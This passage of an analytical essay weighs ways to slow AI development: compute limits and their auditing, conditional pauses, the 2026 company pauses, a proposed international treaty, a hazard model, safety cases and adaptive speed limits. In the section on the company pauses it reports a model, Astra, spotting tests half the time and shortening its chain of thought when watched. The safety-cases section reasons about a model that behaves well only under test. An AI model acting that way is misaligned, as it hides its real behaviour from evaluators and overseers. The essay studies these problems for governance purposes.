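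The length of a delay is also a poor measure of how much it improves safety. Anthropic says postponing its training run let it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix what by its own count were more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many of these may have been trivial. But if even a few would have let somebody steal a model, the postponement achieved more than its two or three days suggest.

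A wide restriction is harder to defend, and the best defence is that it frees compute to serve customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute used for this rises from 19 to 51 per cent, a 2.7-fold increase. Scientists could then use existing models more, and perhaps more cheaply, while stronger ones are delayed.

Suppose that a research limit delays the benefits of stronger systems by 12 months, and that a share s of all the medical benefit needs such systems. To make up for the loss, the extra compute would have to bring forward the rest of the benefit by

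12 × s/(1 − s) months

If s is 30 per cent, this is about five months, which seems possible if scientists are short of compute but not if they are waiting for clinical trials. If s is 90 per cent, it is nine years, which no amount of extra compute for today's models could achieve. People who expect superintelligence to cure ageing will therefore regard a wide research limit as nearly as bad as a pause, while those who expect most of the gains to come from using existing models well could support the limit even for medical reasons.

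### Work that is both safe and dangerous

A targeted restriction must also define what counts as making AI more capable. In 2017 Paul Christiano and others published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They were partly trying to make AI safer, but companies later used it to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. A regulator in 2017 could have classified the research as work on safety or as work on capabilities.

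Larsen and Dean admit they can't precisely define capabilities work. They count compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole, but Christiano's method would then have to compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 15 per cent. If the most useful alignment research needs large experiments on frontier models, a limit defined this way could slow the work that the delay is meant to allow.

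Anthropic's waiting period has the opposite weakness. It exempts alignment, security and other safety work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that the company decides for itself which work qualifies. Suppose engineers ask a new model to make a safety experiment run twice as fast. The code it writes could also speed up the next training run without anyone breaking the rule.

Lifland and colleagues try to avoid the classification problem. Under their rule, a company would have to publish the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to find a better training method would have to give the method to its rivals, so it would have little reason to cheat. That might work well within one country. But Chinese companies and anyone else willing to use the method without restrictions would get it too, so a mistake in classification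 could speed up the least careful developers.

### Hiding the restricted work

A company could also break the rule. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on research, including a waiting period, requires auditors to account for all of a company's compute. Otherwise the company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

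The proposed system would have companies record every job on their chips, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. A longer version of the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), recommends that companies also describe about 30 projects not classified as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each project uses. If a company had mislabelled 10 per cent of its non-capabilities compute, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project, but the chance would fall to 45 per cent if it had mislabelled only 2 per cent. The auditor would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

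Dean and Larsen concede that this basic system is too weak to verify a slowdown. They worry most about companies using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work, both of which can happen without deliberate deception. With stronger auditing, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company with a 15 per cent limit could be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the rule allows. Without a limit, the same error would hardly change the company's 66 per cent. A given auditing error therefore weakens a tight restriction more than a loose one. Regulators who want the full year of delay would have to set the limit below 15 per cent or find better auditors.

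## Test slowdowns that depend on conditions

A limit on research compute delays stronger models even if they would have been safe. A conditional slowdown can avoid some of this unnecessary delay, because it starts, stops or tightens only when something specific happens, such as a failed safety test. If nothing goes wrong, it hardly delays new cures. But somebody has to write the condition, check whether it has been met, and act on the result even when that is expensive.

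### Four kinds of condition

| Condition | Example | Risk it reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger trigger | Stop training if a model can carry out serious cyberattacks alone | Forgone benefits, because nobody waits without a reason | The test misses dangerous systems or rejects safe ones |
| Criterion for resuming | Restart when outside assessors put the danger below an agreed level | Restarting while the system is still dangerous | Nobody can meet the standard |
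| Time limit | Stop for at most 12 months | A permanent pause, and the loss of a lead | Time runs out before researchers have finished |
| Reciprocity | Stop only while rivals stop too | Displacement | Rivals cheat, or everyone waits for someone else to go first |

A danger trigger can cause much less delay than pausing every system. Suppose that one new system in five is dangerous, and that a test catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones but also rejects 10 per cent of the safe ones. If every rejection leads to a one-year pause, developers pause for 20 per cent of systems, and the average delay is 2.4 months instead of 12. But 8 per cent of all systems are dangerous and still pass the test. A stricter pass mark would catch more of them but would also stop more safe systems.

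Unlike a plain ban, a pause with a criterion for resuming gives developers a way to end it. But if the criterion is proof that a system can never do harm, the pause amounts to a ban. A time limit prevents this and caps how much of their lead developers can lose, but a company that dislikes the pause can wait for it to expire. All the chips accumulated during the pause can also come into use on the same day, unless the limits on training rise in steps.

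A time limit and a test criterion can conflict. If 12 months pass and the system still fails its test, developers may restart under the time limit but not under the criterion. A proposal that includes both has to specify which takes precedence.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026 in response to a danger, though accounts differ on what the danger was. 80,000 Hours reports that the company found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering a joint slowdown, says the pause was a response to the attack on Hugging Face and adds that OpenAI also paused work on Astra. Both accounts could be true, since the attack showed what a model with those skills might do.

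The trigger did make OpenAI stop an expensive project, but the decision to go ahead afterwards is harder to defend. The safety testers found that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. It also wrote much less in its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, when it learned that someone was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. If an inconclusive result is good enough for release, the pause had a time limit but no real criterion for resuming.

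Anthropic delayed its own work at least twice in 2026. It held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reports. It later delayed the pre-training of its next model, and that delay was still in force at the beginning of December, with a new start date in January. The delay is mainly meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and to improve alignment. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share listing filing on 26 October, where it included the delay among the risks to investors.

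Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. The blogger accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The objection about who decides is fair, but Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check both the dates and the security work if the company let them publish their findings.

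OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's postponement of a training run are delays of weeks, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if a condition required it to give up its lead.

### Getting rivals to stop too

In June 2026 Anthropic promised to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That is a good objection to a promise that depends on every rival, but one that depended only on the two or three closest would be much easier to trigger and would still deal with most of the displacement.

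A pacing agreement could also be illegal for American companies. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat it as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids. An existing law on joint research gives companies only partial protection. Those that want to slow down together would therefore probably need the government to take part, or Congress to pass an exemption.

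Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause according to who imposes them:

- **A front-runner spends its own lead.** It takes extra precautions while it is still ahead. This needs no regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, unless the case for caution is so clear that the competitor stops too.
- **A government imposes a moratorium.** This can last longer, and so it can also last too long. Bostrom thinks that is less likely if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence.
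- **Countries agree on a prohibition.** If they enforce it tightly, development can't continue anywhere, so a mistaken ban could last indefinitely. If they enforce it loosely, work continues in the least cooperative countries and in secret programmes.

The pauses that best prevent displacement are therefore also the hardest to end. A front-runner that pauses alone can't get stuck in the pause, because its rivals will force it to resume, but they may also limit the pause to a few months. Bostrom suggests a compromise if American and Chinese projects are level, in which both countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. He also thinks that a rule allowing deployment once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that regulators would struggle to write the standards precisely enough.

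In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that is the most detailed attempt at an international prohibition. The institute has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids any new training run using more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, exceeded it about fourfold. People could keep using existing models.

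Most of the proposal is about making reciprocity work between countries that don't trust each other. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones by tracking supply chains and electricity use. Researchers would also have to stop work that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. This ban is the hardest part to verify because a few people can develop an idea without a data centre. The plan relies on interviews and whistleblowers to catch them.

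Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and create some routes to authoritarian control, though they say it would create fewer than the present course does. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, and outline stages by which countries could build up to it.

The treaty's weak point is its condition for ending the halt. The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence without catastrophic risk, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. But as with the proposed ban on superintelligence, an equal chance that the halt never ends would cancel its benefit for people now alive. A treaty this strong therefore needs a condition for resuming development that someone could realistically meet.

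### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for development

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out when a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay. In the model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its AI stronger, and safety research. The modelled period runs from when AI can do all of the company's software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

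The danger at any moment is

hazard = (state risk of the current model + step risk of building a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S grows by 0.69, the hazard halves. Knowledge that researchers gain early goes on protecting every later model.

The regulator promises to keep the hazard at or below 0.049 a month, which means a chance of just under 5 per cent that a catastrophe happens in a given month. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. Twelve months is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

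Whether both promises are possible depends on how productive safety research is:

1. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can be more than 1. At this rate a catastrophe would happen after about 11 days on average.)
2. That is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times.
3. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months on Gan's assumptions, and all of them together about 17.2.
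4. The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 it would have taken anyway and the 12 months of allowed delay.
5. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), the company can't finish in time. It must either exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline.

Pausing at a different moment or doing the research in a different order doesn't help, because the researchers still have to produce the same amount of knowledge. The minimum is also optimistic, since a company that spends everything on safety never builds the final model.

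Gan therefore looks for a plan that would work. For the first 12 months, the company stops making its models stronger and uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that time. The company can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Every model arrives a year late. The company can keep both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

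| Productivity of safety research (1 = Gan's assumption) | Danger to later models that a month of ordinary safety research removes | Can the regulator promise both? | Catastrophe risk under the plan | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | Less than 4.8% | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | 4.8% to 5.8% | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | 5.8% | Yes | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | 8.3% | Yes | 8% | 4.1% |

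In the third row, the plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. The 13 per cent understates the loss, because customers get nothing for the first two and a half years. The five-year figure is low only because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes later. Some of those customers are scientists who use existing models to look for drugs, so the plan would stop work that most slowdowns would let continue. Customers lose much less in the last row because the company works solely on safety research for only 7.5 months, then uses 39 per cent of its computing power to serve them.

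If the regulator is wrong about how productive safety research is, a rule can't keep both its dates and its ceiling on danger. A rule that keeps only the ceiling would delay development by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. Rules that fix how a company uses its computing power keep their dates, but the danger varies. One such rule, which sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if the safety research achieved nothing, because people would live with dangerous models for longer.

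### Judgements, not measurements

All these percentages come from assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the one-year lead from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues. They also assumed that strict outside assessment would cut the risk to about 40 per cent. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so nobody knows which row of the table applies.

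Other forecasters think catastrophe is much less likely. Gan cites a group that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median answers of 5 to 10 per cent. If the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion, the required productivity doesn't change. But if the ceiling stays the same and the risk at full speed is 10 per cent, the same formula gives a required productivity of about 0.21 instead of 0.57. The two promises are hard to combine mainly because the assumed risk is so high relative to the ceiling.

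The plan also relies on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of that knowledge became obsolete as models advanced, the plan would work only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes.

The ceiling on the hazard does little by itself to limit the total risk. A company could stay just below it for 30 months and still have a 77 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The predicted risk is only 8 per cent because the hazard gets close to the ceiling only at the end. As Gan acknowledges, a regulator who wants to limit the total risk should cap it directly.

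### Early months or late ones?

Gan finds that a month of delay is worth more near the beginning, which seems to contradict Bostrom's case for pausing late. In Gan's model, a month's pause reduces the total hazard by

(share of later danger that the month's research removes × danger still to come) − danger of running the current model for another month

At the start, nearly all the danger is still to come and the current model is fairly harmless, so a one-month pause reduces the total hazard of 1.386 by 0.117. By month 16 of 18, little danger is left to prevent and the current model has become very dangerous, so a pause increases the total hazard.

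Bostrom and Gan disagree because they start from different assumptions. Bostrom treats a finished system as safe to study and expects researchers to learn far faster once they have it. In the main scenario, Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its findings never go out of date.

Changing those assumptions brings the two closer. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of early knowledge is lost on the way, the best 12-month pause in Gan's model begins after 9.2 months. It reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 27 per cent, whereas an immediate pause reduces it to 30. Compared with the best pause, pausing immediately leaves the risk 3 percentage points higher, and not pausing at all leaves it 48 points higher. The much larger gain that Bostrom assumes might well favour an even later pause, but only if keeping the finished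 system were reasonably safe, which the attack on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt.

A ceiling can also rule out the best date to begin a pause. In the same version of the model, with a ceiling about three times as high, both promises are kept only if a 12-month pause begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. Researchers learn too little about the final models from earlier pauses, and later ones begin after the company has exceeded the ceiling.

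Gan's "early" is not very early either, because Gan measures time from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering. The result is therefore compatible with Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023.

### Pacing by safety cases

A limit on danger works only if someone can estimate the danger. Under the usual proposal, companies submit a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use), and outside assessors judge it. Amodei similarly wants companies to stop training or deploying a model that reaches certain capabilities unless their safety and security have improved to match.

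Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that this kind of regime would be ideal if governments ran it well. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient. They could move ahead whenever their safety case was strong, which would give researchers more time with capable models. But Lifland and colleagues warned that risk estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could easily abuse them. In December, Lifland said he disagreed with Amodei about relying on safety cases now and preferred limits on research compute. He still wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models. He expects disputed decisions but thinks they are better than trusting companies to judge their own products.

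Astra shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. Suppose assessors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would behave well only when it recognised a test, which happens half the time. If the model passes one test, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 11 per cent. Five independent passes would bring it below 1 per cent. But a more cautious dangerous model might behave well whenever it had the slightest suspicion that it was being tested. It would then pass all five tests, and the assessors couldn't distinguish it from a safe model by the results.

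Lifland's preference therefore makes sense for now, since auditors can count chips much more reliably than they can estimate the risk of a takeover. But someone who expects large medical benefits from stronger AI has good reason to want safety cases to replace compute limits as soon as the tests improve.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

A limit could also start low and rise as people learn more. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo show that such a rule has some unusual advantages. They consider a technology that is either good or dangerous, and that nobody can scale back once a company has scaled it up. People learn about it by scaling it up, which risks an irreversible mistake, and by waiting, which delays the benefits.

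The company in their model knows at least as much as the regulator but has different interests. It may gain more than the rest of society if things go well, or suffer less if they go badly. The regulator limits expansion of the technology to the pace it would choose itself, using only its own information. The company may go more slowly, and the regulator adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. For example, it might double the permitted scale after a year of good results and freeze it after a bad one.

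Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no system of taxes or limits gives society a better worst-case guarantee than this rule, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ within these bounds. If a company that is keener on the technology than everyone else still decides to go below the limit, it has probably learned something worrying or is waiting for news, and society benefits from its caution too. The rule's drawback is that a company that privately knows the technology is safe must wait for the regulator to find out.

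They also prove that, among the rules with the best guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace halfway through, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This matters because companies plan around what they expect a regulator to do. An adaptive limit already provides for loosening after good years, but if a government announces a ten-year ban that it will obviously want to lift after two good years, companies will keep buying chips in the meantime.

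The proof assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled up and can enforce a hard limit, and it leaves out foreign rivals. It also doesn't establish what the limit should be. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely and someone who thinks it probable could both adopt an adaptive speed limit, but the first might set it near the present pace and the second close to zero.
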